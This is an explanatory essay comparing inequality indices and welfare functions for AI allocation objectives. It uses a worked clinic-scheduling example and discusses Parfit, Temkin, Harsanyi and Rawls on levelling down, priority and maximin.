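| Gini | 2δ(j − i)/(n²μ) | The gap in rank |
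| Theil | δ ln(xⱼ/xᵢ)/(nμ) | The ratio of the two benefits |
| Atkinson | Proportional to δ(xᵢ^(−ε) − xⱼ^(−ε)) | The two benefits, each raised to −ε |

Policy C shows the difference well because its two lowest neighbourhoods, with 5 and 8 units, are as far apart as its two highest, with 12 and 15. The next table shows how much each index falls when one unit moves from the better-off to the worse-off neighbourhood in each pair.

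| One unit moves in policy C | Gini | Theil | Atkinson, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 15 to 12 | 0.0080 | 0.0030 | 0.0025 |
| From 8 to 5 | 0.0080 | 0.0062 | 0.0241 |

The Gini falls by the same amount in both cases, since each transfer crosses one rank. The Theil index falls about twice as much when the transfer goes to the lowest neighbourhood, and the Atkinson index nearly ten times as much.

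The rankings reverse because policy C becomes policy B through two transfers with opposite effects on inequality. One moves 2 units from the lowest neighbourhood to the middle one, which increases inequality. The other moves 3 units from the highest to the second lowest, which reduces it.

| Profile | Gini | Theil | Atkinson, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: 5, 8, 10, 12, 15 | 0.192 | 0.060 | 0.130 |
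| After the lowest gives 2 to the middle: 3, 8, 12, 12, 15 | 0.224 | 0.101 | 0.277 |
| After the highest gives 3 to the second lowest: 3, 11, 12, 12, 12 (B) | 0.152 | 0.080 | 0.258 |

The Gini index weights each transfer by the number of ranks it crosses, so the helpful transfer (3 units across three ranks) outweighs the harmful one (2 units across two ranks) by 9 to 4. In the Theil index, the loss to a neighbourhood that had only 5 units outweighs the gain to one that had 8. In the Atkinson index at ε = 2, the helpful transfer offsets only about an eighth of the increase in inequality caused by the harmful one.

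The Theil and Atkinson indices rank C and D differently because they give different weight to changes at the top and bottom of the distribution. To get from C to D, the clinic can move 3 units from the second highest neighbourhood to the highest, then raise the lowest from 5 to 8 by taking from the two just below the highest. The first move adds 0.027 to the Theil index and the second subtracts only 0.019, so D is less equal than C on that index. On the Atkinson index at ε = 2, the first move adds 0.024 and the second subtracts 0.055, so D is more equal.

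### The value judgement behind each formula

Someone who uses the Gini accepts that a transfer's importance depends on how many people rank between the giver and the receiver, not on how much either of them has. Sen, whom Schröder quotes in *Mythical Measures* (2015), asked why a transfer between two millionaires should count as much as the same transfer between poor people.

The Theil index is based on the judgement that only proportions matter, so a small transfer from someone with 20 to someone with 10 reduces it exactly as much as the same transfer from someone with 10 to someone with 5. This suits a benefit for which doubling matters equally at every level. The index works poorly when the person with 5 is below some minimum, such as the number of visits needed to manage a pregnancy safely, and the person with 10 is well above it.

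The Atkinson index with ε above 0 gives more weight to the transfer between the two poorer people, and ε sets how much more. A developer who uses it has to write down a value for ε, so a critic can see and dispute that judgement. But if the software supplies a default, the choice is as hidden as it is with the Gini.

### Reading ε as a leaky transfer

A value of ε means little by itself. To interpret it, Atkinson suggested a thought experiment, which Schwartz and Winship retell. One person has twice as much as another. Someone takes a unit from the richer person to give to the poorer one, but loses part of it on the way. How much must arrive for the transfer to be worthwhile? Such losses are common. If a nurse moves an hour of work from a neighbourhood beside the clinic to a remote one, travel uses up part of the hour.

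In the welfare function behind the Atkinson index, a small gain to a person with benefit x raises welfare by x^(−ε) per unit. If a richer person with benefit 2x gives up a small amount and a fraction t of it reaches a poorer person with benefit x, then for each unit given up, welfare falls by (2x)^(−ε) and rises by t times x^(−ε). These changes cancel when t = 2^(−ε).

| ε | Share that must arrive if the giver has twice as much | Share that must arrive if the giver has four times as much |
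|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% |

The last column applies to policy B, where the top neighbourhoods have 12 and the lowest has 3. At ε = 2, taking an hour's worth of benefit from the top is justified even if only four minutes' worth reaches the bottom. The formula ε = −ln t / ln 2 gives a person's ε from t, the smallest share of a transfer that must arrive for them to accept it when the giver has twice as much as the recipient. If t is 40 per cent, ε is about 1.3.

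These limits apply to the welfare function, and using an index alone permits far larger losses. In *The Effect on Inequality of Changing One or Two Incomes*, Lambert and Lanza take five people with incomes of $200, $500, $800, $1,100 and $2,400, and move a dollar from the person with $1,100 to the person with $500. At ε = 1, up to 55 cents of that dollar can be lost in the transfer before welfare falls. The Atkinson index with the same ε does not rise until the loss exceeds $1.09, at which point the person with $1,100 has lost a dollar and the person with $500 has lost 9 cents. An AI system that minimised the index would therefore accept some changes that leave both people worse off.

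Lambert and Lanza trace this to a benchmark income for each index and distribution. Raising an income below the benchmark reduces measured inequality, and raising one above it increases measured inequality. In policy C, the middle neighbourhood has 10, which lies between the benchmarks of 9.3 for the Atkinson index at ε = 2 and 10.6 for the Theil index.

If the clinic gives that neighbourhood one extra unit without taking any from the others, the Theil index falls slightly, from 0.0604 to 0.0599, and the Gini falls from 0.192 to 0.188, but the Atkinson index rises from 0.130 to 0.134. Whether this gain for an average neighbourhood counts as reducing inequality therefore depends on the index. The Gini's benchmark is a rank instead of an income, and it always lies in the upper half of the distribution.

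### Why one zero can decide the Atkinson index

When ε is 1, the EDE is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n benefits. If one benefit is zero, the EDE is therefore zero and the index is 1, its maximum. When ε is above 1, the formula raises each benefit to a negative power, so a benefit's term grows without limit as the benefit approaches zero. The final exponent is also negative, so the EDE approaches zero. When ε is below 1, a zero benefit adds nothing to the sum, but the other benefits still count.

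In the leaky transfer, the required share t shrinks towards zero as the receiver's benefit approaches zero, for any positive ε. Once ε reaches 1, however, no amount given to everybody else can compensate for one person having nothing. Some people would accept that for survival or basic medical care, but it is hard to accept for most things that AI systems allocate.

Software often avoids the problem by altering the data. *A Fair, Flexible, Zero-Waste Digital Electricity Market* (2025), a thesis on an algorithmic market for electricity, reports the Atkinson index at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1. At ε = 1, it excludes participants whose value is zero from the geometric mean. Suppose four neighbourhoods get 10 each and a fifth gets nothing. The geometric mean of the four is 10 and the average of all five is 8, so the index is 1 − 10/8 = −0.25, which is lower than the value for perfect equality, 0. If the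 average also excludes the fifth neighbourhood, the index is 0. Either way, the neighbourhood with nothing no longer counts against the policy.

Replacing the zero with a small positive number works no better, because the result depends on the number chosen. If the lowest neighbourhood in policy B had nothing, the index at ε = 1 would be 0.52 if the developer entered 0.1 and 0.70 if they entered 0.01. A developer who expects real zeros should keep ε below 1 or use an index that allows zeros.

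### How a bystander can reverse the Gini

Suppose the clinic's data also include a sixth neighbourhood, which gets 8 whether the scheduler follows B or D. By the Gini, B was more equal than D without this neighbourhood (0.152 against 0.160), but D is more equal than B once it is included (0.144 against 0.167).

This happens because the newcomer adds less to D's sum of gaps than to B's. Four of D's neighbourhoods already have 8, so the newcomer differs only from the one with 18 and raises the sum by 10, from 40 to 50. In B, it differs from all five and raises the sum by 20, from 38 to 58. Both sums are then divided by 348. A bystander with 12 would instead have widened B's lead, to 0.129 against 0.167.

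The Theil and Atkinson rankings cannot reverse in this way when the two policies have equal totals. Each index adds up one term per neighbourhood, and each term depends only on that neighbourhood's benefit and the overall average. A bystander with 8 adds the same term to both policies, so the policy with the larger sum before still has the larger sum after. The Theil index, for example, falls from 0.080 to 0.072 for B and from 0.069 to 0.062 for D. Schwartz and Winship point out that most common inequality measures are built on such sums and that the Gini is the exception, because it depends on differences between pairs.

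Whether this is a defect depends on what makes inequality bad. If each person's claim depends only on how well they fare, someone unaffected by a decision should not influence it. But theories of relative deprivation hold that people judge their lives by comparison with others. On that view, a neighbourhood with a benefit of 8 is in a different position when most others also have 8 than when most have 12.

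If an AI system uses the Gini index to choose between policies, an engineer can change which policy wins by including more or fewer people in the dataset, without changing what either policy does for anyone affected by the choice.

### The generalized entropy family

Cowell (2003), in *Theil, inequality and the structure of income distribution*, shows that Theil's original idea leads naturally to a very general class of measures. The generalized entropy index with parameter c is:

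E(c) = Σᵢ [(xᵢ/μ)^c − 1] / [n c(c − 1)]

The formula is undefined at c = 1 and c = 0, but it approaches the Theil index as c approaches 1 and the mean log deviation, which is the average of ln(μ/xᵢ), as c approaches 0. Speicher and colleagues mostly used the c = 2 version for classifiers.

| c | B | C | D | Most to least equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.051 | 0.058 | 0.096 | B, C, D |
| 2 | 0.062 | 0.058 | 0.080 | C, B, D |
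| 1 (Theil) | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.069 | C, D, B |
| 0 (mean log deviation) | 0.112 | 0.066 | 0.061 | D, C, B |
| −1 | 0.174 | 0.075 | 0.056 | D, C, B |

Lower values of c put more weight on the bottom of the distribution. At c = 2, the effect of a small transfer depends only on the absolute gap between the two benefits, so moving a unit from 15 to 12 counts as much as moving one from 8 to 5. Above 2, the transfer between the better-off pair counts more. Lambert and Lanza cite a remark by the economist Anthony Shorrocks that indices with c above 2 reflect little concern for equalising anything, except perhaps among the very rich. Fairness software that reports both c = 1 and c = 2 can therefore give different answers about B and D.

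The Atkinson family is the part of this family with c below 1, in a different form. Setting c = 1 − ε, Lambert and Lanza give the conversion for every ε except 1:

A(ε) = 1 − [1 − ε(1 − ε)E(1 − ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

At ε = 1, the Atkinson index is 1 − e^(−L), where L is the mean log deviation. The conversion preserves the order, so the rows for c = 0 and c = −1 match the Atkinson rankings at ε = 1 and ε = 2. As ε approaches 0, the Atkinson index also approaches 0, but its ranking approaches that of the Theil index. This is why the Theil index and the Atkinson index at ε = 0.5 rank the three policies alike.

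No value of c, in the table or outside it, produces the Gini's order of B, D, C. That order requires B to be more equal than D, which happens only when c is above a threshold between 1 and 2, and D to be more equal than C, which happens only when c is below a threshold between 0 and 0.5.

Schwartz and Winship claim more broadly that an index must rank distributions in the same way as some member of this family if it rises with a sum of one term per person, obeys the transfer principle, and ignores scale and population size. This shows how unusual the Gini is, because a developer who wants its ranking of these three policies has to give up either the sum of separate terms or one of the other properties.

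### Criticisms of the Gini and reasons to keep it

*Some Considerations Relating to the Measurement and Mitigation of Inequality* (Subramanian, 2025) gives an example of how the Gini does not reflect where a transfer happens. Five people have incomes of 10, 20, 25, 45 and 50. The second poorest gives 5 to the poorest, and the second richest gives 5 to the richest, leaving 15, 15, 25, 40 and 55. The Gini is 0.28 before and after, but the Theil index falls from 0.134 to 0.130 because it gives more weight to the improvement at the bottom.

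Subramanian is not convinced that the Gini is wrong here. The change helps the poorest person but also makes the richest one richer, and it isn't obvious that the good must outweigh the bad. Under Subramanian's own index, which combines the Gini with a measure of how far the richest person is above the average, the change would be for the worse. The objection to the Gini is therefore strongest for people who already believe the poorest deserve priority.

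The Gini is more commonly criticised for being too sensitive to the middle of the distribution. Atkinson made this criticism in 1970, and statistical agencies have repeated it. Gastwirth argues that this criticism is mistaken, because the effect of a small transfer depends only on the difference in rank between giver and recipient, which is greatest between the top and the bottom. In an example with nine incomes based on American data for 2013, moving $10,000 from the richest household to the poorest lowers the Gini by 0.031, while moving the same amount to the median household lowers it by only 0.012.

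Both sides are right, but about different comparisons. Gastwirth compares transfers across different numbers of ranks, while Atkinson compares transfers across equal gaps in income. More people usually have incomes between two points near the middle than between two equally distant points in the tails. Suppose 199 patients have between 9 and 10 hours of care and only one has between 2 and 3. A small transfer from a patient with 10 hours to one with 9 then lowers the Gini 100 times as much as the same transfer from a patient with 3 hours to one with 2, which is a serious drawback for a scheduler that compares hours.

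The Gini still has practical advantages. If no benefits are negative, it lies between 0 and 1 − 1/n, so it stays below 1 for any population. The Theil index has a maximum of ln n, which is 1.6 for five people and 13.8 for a million, so a reader can't interpret a value without knowing the population size. The Gini also accepts zeros without adjustment, unlike the Atkinson index at ε = 1 and above. The electricity thesis uses the Gini as its headline statistic partly because it is bounded and easy to interpret.

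The Gini also has the advantage of being familiar. *Higher-order Gini indices* (2025) notes that the World Bank and the OECD use it as a headline indicator. *Which inequality measure should be used?* treats the choice of index as an ethical question, not a statistical one, but adds that a public official or journalist may know the Gini and not the Atkinson index. People can more easily challenge a figure they understand. Gastwirth points out that an agency may find it hard to choose one member of a family such as Atkinson's, since each emphasises a different part of the distribution. An agency that uses the Gini avoids this choice, but only because the Gini's emphasis is already fixed.

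On national income data, the choice of index often matters less than it does for policies B, C and D. *Measuring inequality and social stratification with Lorenz curvature* (2026) found that the country rankings from the Gini, the Theil index and the Atkinson index at ε = 0.5 were extremely correlated. In the older data on twelve countries, Schwartz and Winship found that the Gini and an Atkinson index with ε between 0.55 and 0.95 ranked at most two pairs of countries differently.

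That agreement comes from the shape of national income distributions, not from the formulas. Over the same range of ε, the Atkinson index ranks B as the least equal of the three policies, while the Gini ranks it as the most equal. An AI system comparing a few possible allocations among a small number of groups can easily face profiles as irregular as these.

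## From an index to a decision: welfare functions, priority to the worse off, and maximin

A scheduler that only minimises an inequality index chooses E over D, even though E leaves all five neighbourhoods with less. A developer who wants to keep the index has to include the size of the benefits in the objective as well. Some ways of doing this fix the problem completely, but others still allow it at certain settings.

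### Levelling down

Moving from D to E is levelling down, which reduces inequality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) used such cases to object to views on which inequality is bad in itself, not only because of its effects. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in one respect, however it is done. Anyone who holds such a view about natural inequalities must accept that blinding the sighted would be in one way better, even though the blind would gain nothing.

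The objection is that the loss of sight brings no gain at all, which is a stronger claim than that the loss far outweighs the gain in equality. Most egalitarians can accept the weaker claim, as Parfit grants, because they also care how well off people are. Applied to the clinic, the objection means that policy E has nothing in its favour when D is available.

The philosopher Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, replies that the objection gets most of its force from a rarely stated assumption he calls the Slogan, which holds that an outcome can be worse in some way only if it is worse for somebody. He gives two examples against it. In the first, a generation can use up natural resources and have children now, or conserve resources and have children a few years later. The later children would be different people, so using up the resources makes nobody worse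 off, yet most people think it the worse policy. In the second, sinners are better off than saints in the afterlife, although both do better than they would under a just arrangement. Many people would think this bad in some way even though it is worse for no one.

If an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, unfairness may be one of the things that makes it worse. Temkin therefore accepts that a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some people are. But he thinks equality is only one of several things that matter, so he does not conclude that anyone should blind the sighted.

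Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, answers that the levelling-down objection does not need the Slogan. A critic of levelling down can accept that punishing wrongdoers as they deserve might make an outcome better in one way without benefiting anyone. The critic only has to deny that it is in any way better when everyone suffers misfortunes that leave them equally badly off. Parfit finds this denial plausible but admits that the objection is not decisive.

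A developer can reject the bare index without settling this dispute. Parfit and Temkin would both choose D over E, and only someone who cared only about equality would disagree. The dispute matters more for a choice such as A against D, where some neighbourhoods gain and another loses, because it affects whether the inequality in A is a reason against it.

### Subtracting a penalty

The simplest way to bring back the size of the benefits is to maximise the average benefit minus a multiple of the index:

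Score = μ − λG

Here μ is the average, G is the Gini index, and λ is the weight on inequality, which the developer chooses. E scores 7 for every λ because its Gini index is 0. Each of the other policies scores below 7 once λ is large enough.

| Policy | Average | Gini | E scores higher when λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 0.309 | 22.7 |
| B | 10 | 0.152 | 19.7 |
| C | 10 | 0.192 | 15.6 |
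| D | 10 | 0.160 | 18.75 |

With λ at 20, a scheduler that had to choose between D and E would choose E, which leaves every neighbourhood with less than D does. With all five policies available, it would choose A when λ is below 22.7 and E when λ is above it. It would never choose B, C or D, so a small change in λ can move the clinic from the policy with the largest total to the one with the smallest.

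The penalty creates a bad incentive even before E overtakes D. Giving a little more to the best-off neighbourhood raises both the average and the Gini, and the score falls if λ is greater than μ / ((n − 1)/n − G). For D this limit is 10 / (0.8 − 0.16), or about 15.6. Above it, the scheduler can raise the score by withholding benefit from the top neighbourhood, even if nobody else could use that benefit.

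The right λ also depends on the units, because the average is an amount of benefit and the Gini has no units. E beats D when λ exceeds 18.75 if the clinic records care in hours, or 1,125 if it records care in minutes. A fixed λ also gives inequality less weight as the programme's benefits grow, because doubling every benefit doubles the average but leaves the Gini unchanged.

A ceiling on the index can produce the same fault. A Gini ceiling of 0.15 rules out A, B, C and D, so the scheduler must choose E. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) shows how a ceiling can be rewritten as a penalty with a suitable λ if a condition called strong duality holds. This condition often fails when the choice is among a short list of separate policies. For example, a ceiling of 0.155 allows only B and E, and the scheduler chooses B for its larger total, but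 no λ makes B the winner among all five.

### Multiplying by one minus the index

The repair for the Atkinson index follows from its definition, 1 − EDE/μ, where EDE is the equally distributed equivalent. Rearranging gives:

μ × (1 − Atkinson) = EDE

Multiplying the average by one minus the index therefore gives the level of benefit that the index compares with the average. Cousins states the same result for the power mean, with exponent p = 1 − ε. The next table shows this calculation at ε = 2 and the same calculation for the Gini.

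| Policy | Average | Atkinson, ε = 2 | EDE | Average × (1 − Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 0.328 | 9.41 | 9.68 |
| B | 10 | 0.258 | 7.42 | 8.48 |
| C | 10 | 0.130 | 8.70 | 8.08 |
| D | 10 | 0.100 | 9.00 | 8.40 |
| E | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

A ranks first and E last in both columns on the right. The order of the rest differs between the two columns because the three policies with equal averages keep their order under each index.

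A leads D only narrowly at ε = 2. The EDE at this setting is 5 divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the benefits, so a smaller sum is better. The lowest benefit is 4 under A and 8 under D, which makes A's sum larger by 0.125. The other four neighbourhoods get more under A, which reduces its sum by 0.149. At ε = 3, the lowest benefit counts for more, and D leads.

No value of ε puts E above D. The EDE rises whenever anyone's benefit rises, and it is never lower than the lowest benefit. For every ε, D's EDE is therefore at least 8 and E's is 7.

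Multiplying the average by (1 − index) can produce a score that falls when somebody gains and nobody loses. With the Theil index, this happens when someone who has more than about 2.7 times the average gets more. Suppose four neighbourhoods have 2 each and a fifth has 32. The score is 1.35, and if the fifth neighbourhood's benefit rises to 40, the score falls to 0.69. The problem does not appear in the five policies here, because no neighbourhood has more than twice the average. A developer who builds a score this way should check for it.

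Cousins also derives the power mean from axioms, so a developer can see what they accept by using it. More benefit for anyone must be better, which person has which amount must not matter, and small changes in benefits must not cause jumps in the ranking. The ranking of two policies must not depend on people whose benefits are the same under both, and it must not change when all benefits are multiplied by the same number. Only rankings that a power mean could produce meet these conditions. Two further conditions fix the scale, so that doubling every benefit doubles the score and a profile of all ones scores 1. The transfer principle then restricts p to 1 or below.

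The Gini version satisfies all of these conditions except the one about unaffected people, which it violates in the earlier example where a bystander reversed the ranking of B and D. Whether that condition is reasonable is one of the main disagreements between egalitarians and prioritarians.

If the numbers measure harm instead of benefit, the exponent has to change. For waiting times or errors, Cousins minimises a power mean with p of at least 1, which gives more weight to the largest harm. Suppose two patients either wait 10 days each, or 2 and 16 days. With p = 2, the scores are 10 and 11.4, so the equal waits are better because their score is lower. Subtracting waits from a maximum turns them into benefits, but the choice of maximum can change which option scores higher. With a maximum of 20 days, the benefits are (10, 10) or (18, 4), and the equal waits score higher at ε = 1, by 10 to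 8.5. With a maximum of 100 days, they are (90, 90) or (98, 84), and the unequal waits score higher, by 90.7 to 90. Cousins shows that as the maximum grows, any power mean of the benefits approaches their plain average.

A welfare function also gives exact answers where careful people are unsure. Parfit compares a population in which everyone is at 150 with one in which half are at 200 and half at some lower level N. Someone who values both equality and benefit must decide how low N can go before the equal population is better, and Parfit suggests that the question may be hard to answer for values such as 120 to 150. The boundary is 112.5 under the EDE with ε = 1, 120 under the EDE with ε = 2, and 133 under the average times (1 − Gini). This precision comes from the formulas and is no extra reason to believe any of the three answers.

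### Generalized Gini weights

The average times (1 − Gini) is also a weighted sum, with weights of 9/25, 7/25, 5/25, 3/25 and 1/25 on the benefits from lowest to highest. For D, the score is (72 + 56 + 40 + 24 + 18)/25 = 8.40, as in the table. All the weights are positive, so the score cannot fall when someone gains.

These weights explain why A beats D. The lowest neighbourhood has 4 less in A than in D, which subtracts 4 × 9 = 36 points. The others have 2, 4, 8 and 10 more, which adds 14, 20, 24 and 10 points, or 68 in total.

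The ordinary Gini gives the worst off less priority than its reputation might suggest. With n people, the lowest benefit has weight 2n − 1 and the middle one has weight n. A unit of benefit to the worst-off person therefore counts less than twice as much as a unit to the person in the middle, no matter how many people there are or how little the worst off has.

Generalized Gini functions let the developer choose other weights. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) uses weights that are all positive, fall strictly from the lowest benefit to the highest, and add up to 1. Because the weights are positive, a gain for one person always counts as an improvement if nobody loses. Because they fall, a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one also counts as an improvement. The benefits are sorted before they are weighted,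 so it doesn't matter who has which benefit. These conditions exclude both the plain average and maximin.

Within these limits, the weights can still change the winner. If each weight is half the one before, the benefits are multiplied by 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 and the total is divided by 31. D now comes first with 8.32, ahead of A with 8.13. A developer who reports only that the system "maximises generalized Gini welfare" has therefore left out the weights, which determine whether A or D comes first.

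A developer can also safely use the Gini as a penalty by first multiplying it by the average, which gives the absolute Gini. The score is then μ − λμG, which equals the average times (1 − Gini) when λ is 1. All the weights stay positive as long as λ is below n/(n − 1), which is 1.25 for five neighbourhoods, so a λ of 1 or less is safe for a population of any size. The meaning of λ is also the same whether the unit is hours or minutes.

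### Priority without equality

Parfit proposed a different reason for helping the worse off, which he called the Priority View and philosophers now usually call prioritarianism. On this view, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, but inequality itself doesn't matter. Parfit compares this to being high on a mountain, where people find it harder to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. In the same way, a benefit to someone who is badly off matters more because of how badly off they are, and it would matter just as much if nobody were better off.

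Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority*, reduce the view to three claims. Each extra unit of a person's well-being has less moral value the better off that person already is. The moral value of a person's well-being does not depend on how anyone else fares. And people ought to maximise the sum of this moral value. In mathematical form, the prioritarian maximises:

W = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

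Here wᵢ is the well-being of person i, and g is a function that always rises but becomes less steep as well-being increases. If g is the square root, raising someone's well-being from 4 to 5 adds 0.236 to the total, while raising it from 16 to 17 adds 0.123.

This avoids the levelling-down objection. If the clinic cuts the top neighbourhood in D from 18 to 8, one term of the sum falls and the others stay the same, so the prioritarian counts the change as a loss and in no way a gain.

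A prioritarian can rank policies exactly as the Atkinson family does. The function g(x) is the logarithm of x at ε = 1 and −1/x at ε = 2. At ε = 2, the sums are −0.532 for A, −0.556 for D, −0.575 for C, −0.674 for B and −0.714 for E, which is the same order as the EDEs in the table. Otsuka and Voorhoeve point out that the function Kolm and Atkinson devised can therefore count as prioritarian, although both economists described it as egalitarian.

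The match holds only if the number of people is fixed, because adding someone changes a sum, while the EDE is a kind of average. The function g must also be a power or a logarithm, which prioritarianism doesn't require. A prioritarian could instead use g(x) = −e^(−kx), which ranks policies by the gaps between benefits, as the Kolm–Pollak family does.

The third condition is that no chance is involved, or that the system averages over chance in the same way for both the sum and the EDE. Suppose one option uses a coin toss to give two neighbourhoods either 4 each or 12 each, while another gives one neighbourhood 4 and the other 12 for certain. The expected sum of g is the same for both options, whatever g is, but the expected EDE at ε = 2 is 8 for the coin toss and 6 for the certain division. A developer who trains a system to maximise an expected score can therefore get different behaviour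 from the sum and the EDE, even though they rank outcomes identically when no chance is involved.

Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, argues that in some cases egalitarians must prefer one option while prioritarians must find the two equally good. In the coin-toss example, an egalitarian can prefer the toss because it leaves no inequality whichever way the coin lands. Fleurbaey (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, sees less difference between the two views, arguing that someone can value equality and still leave unaffected people out of the comparison. Some egalitarians and prioritarians therefore rank outcomes the same way, he argues, but for different reasons.

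### Why the reason matters

Parfit imagines a world whose two halves do not know of each other, perhaps because nobody has crossed the Atlantic. He compares an outcome where half the people have a well-being of 100 and half have 200 with one where everyone has 140. A prioritarian can prefer the equal outcome because the people at 100 are badly off. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself can prefer it because the other outcome is unequal. But someone who objects to inequality only as a form of unjust treatment has no objection to the unequal outcome, since neither group has done anything to the other.

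These reasons require a scheduler to count different people. With an egalitarian objective, it must know the benefits of everyone in the population, including people whom the choice does not affect. With a prioritarian objective, it can consider only the people affected, but it must know how well off they are in absolute terms, which the amounts the clinic hands out do not show. If the neighbourhood that gets 3 under policy B is the richest and healthiest in the city, a prioritarian may have little objection to B.

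Parfit also distinguishes people who are worse off over their whole lives, people who are worse off now, and people with the most urgent needs. Treating rich people for a painful illness might meet a more urgent need than subsidising seaside holidays for poor people with worse lives. Parfit sets aside priority for urgent needs as a different view, but a clinic would find it hard to ignore them.

The argument for priority applies to well-being, but an AI system usually measures resources, and the same ε can mean different things for each. Suppose well-being is the square root of hours of care. A utilitarian, who adds up well-being without giving anyone moral priority, then ranks divisions of hours as the Atkinson family does at ε = 0.5. A prioritarian who applies ε = 2 to well-being ranks them as someone applying ε = 1.5 to hours would. A critic who thinks ε is too high may therefore be disagreeing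 about how quickly extra care loses its effect, or about how much priority the badly off deserve. Evidence from patients could settle only the first disagreement.

### One person's risk and many people's claims

Otsuka and Voorhoeve accept that it is often right to give a smaller benefit to someone who is worse off rather than a larger one to someone better off, but they deny that prioritarians correctly explain why. Their case begins with a parent of two children, one healthy and one about to become disabled. Moving to the city would leave the healthy child with a lifetime well-being of 60 and the disabled child with 39, while moving to the suburb would leave them with 70 and 30. The suburb has the larger total, but many people would choose the city for the sake of the disabled child.

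Now suppose there is only one child, Cathy, with an even chance of either future. In the city, her well-being would be 60 if she stays healthy and 39 if she doesn't, for an expected 49.5. In the suburb, it would be 70 or 30, for an expected 50. These figures already reflect what someone would prefer on Cathy's behalf after careful thought about the risks, so the suburb is better for her. But a prioritarian who adds up the moral value of final well-being must choose the city, as with two children. At ε = 2, this prioritarian considers the city as good as a certain well-being of 47.3 and the suburb as good as a certain 42.

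Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that such a parent acts against the interests of the only person affected. They also object that prioritarians treat a risk within one life as if it were a conflict between two people. A gain to Ann cannot compensate Ben for his loss, but Cathy, who risks the worse outcome, also has a chance of the better one.

Parfit replies with a case that lies between these two. Tom and Ted are strangers. One is at 10 and the other at 80, and each is equally likely to be the worse off. We can either raise the worse-off man from 10 to 20 or raise the better-off man from 80 to 91. The second act gives each man a higher expected level, 50.5 against 50, yet Otsuka agrees that the first is right. Parfit points out that Tom's prospects would be the same if Ted were not involved. If Tom could justly complain about the second act when Ted is involved, it is hard to see why the same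 complaint would fail when Ted is not.

This reply works against anyone who treats the two cases differently, but it does not show that the prioritarian answer is right in both, since a person could also choose the higher expected benefit in both. *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) argues instead that prioritarianism is a plausible response to the fact that people lead separate lives. If prioritarianism overlooks the unity of each life, that may not matter much in a theory of how to distribute things between people. *In defense of priority (and equality)* also holds that prioritarianism escapes the objection, but only by giving up part of its opposition to egalitarianism.

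The objection is strongest for a system that acts for one person. An assistant that helps a patient choose a treatment should follow the patient's attitude to risk, and has no obvious reason to add further aversion from a theory of distribution. The objection is weaker for a scheduler that divides a fixed number of visits among neighbourhoods, because each visit to one neighbourhood leaves fewer for the others.

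### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave a more general argument against priority in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences between risky prospects satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and that society's ranking does too. Suppose also that society must prefer one prospect to another if it has higher expected utility for some people and lower for nobody. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem shows that society must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities. If everyone counts equally, this sum is the utilitarian total. Applying a curved function g to the utilities before adding them breaks at least one assumption.

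In the case of Tom and Ted, a prioritarian recommends helping the badly off man even though this lowers the expected utility of both men by half a unit. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, whom Parfit credits with first pointing out this conflict, did not think it counted against the Priority View.

Parfit agrees and rejects the assumption about expected utility. An act can be better for everyone in expectation even though everyone knows it will turn out worse for somebody. In this case, they also know it will be worse for whichever man is badly off. Someone who learned which man that was would help him, whichever man it was, so waiting to find out seems pointless. This reasoning doesn't apply to Cathy, because learning her future would change which home is better for her.

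Another reply keeps the assumption about expected utility and applies g to each person's expected well-being instead of their final well-being. The sum then favours the act that raises Tom and Ted to an expected 50.5. But this ranking ignores how unequal the results will be, and the ranking itself no longer satisfies the expected-utility axioms. The other approach applies g to final well-being and then averages over the possible outcomes. Otsuka and Voorhoeve attribute it to Rabinowicz and to the legal scholar Matthew Adler.

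Amartya Sen and John Weymark questioned whether the theorem's utilities measure well-being. The utilities are numbers that represent preferences between gambles, and the axioms don't guarantee that they also measure how well off people are. If well-being is something else, a sum of these utilities could be a sum of curved functions of well-being, and the theorem would be compatible with a ranking that a prioritarian might accept.

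The theorem leaves more room for most AI systems than it first appears to, because it limits how a developer may combine utilities but not how hours of care or sums of money turn into utility. A clinic that accepts all of Harsanyi's assumptions can still maximise the sum of the square roots or logarithms of patients' hours, but it cannot then give further priority to the worse off. The function it chooses must reflect how much the hours are worth to patients.

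### Maximin and leximin

Maximin ranks the options by the worst-off neighbourhood alone, which puts D first with 8, then E with 7, C with 5, A with 4 and B with 3. The power mean's ranking approaches this one as ε grows.

The rule became prominent in ethics through John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people behind a veil of ignorance would choose principles favouring the worst off. Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment to reach the opposite conclusion. Someone with an equal chance of living in each of the five neighbourhoods would expect 14 under A and only 10 under D, and would choose A if the numbers already measured what each life was worth to them. Parfit notes that the two agreed that equal chances lead to maximising the average. However, Rawls denied that people behind the veil may assume equal chances.

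Rawls thought this kind of caution reasonable only when the people choosing have no sound basis for estimating probabilities, care little for what they might gain above the minimum they can secure, and face alternatives that could turn out to be intolerable. The clinic's choice does not clearly meet any of these conditions. Everyone knows how many neighbourhoods there are, patients may care a great deal about getting 16 instead of 8, and whether 4 is intolerable depends on what the visits are for.

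Rawls also meant the principle for a society's basic institutions and the life prospects of large groups within them. It governs social and economic inequalities after other principles have secured equal liberties and fair opportunities. In a 1974 article defending maximin, Rawls said it was not meant for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients. A developer can still use maximin for a scheduler, but needs an argument other than Rawls's authority.

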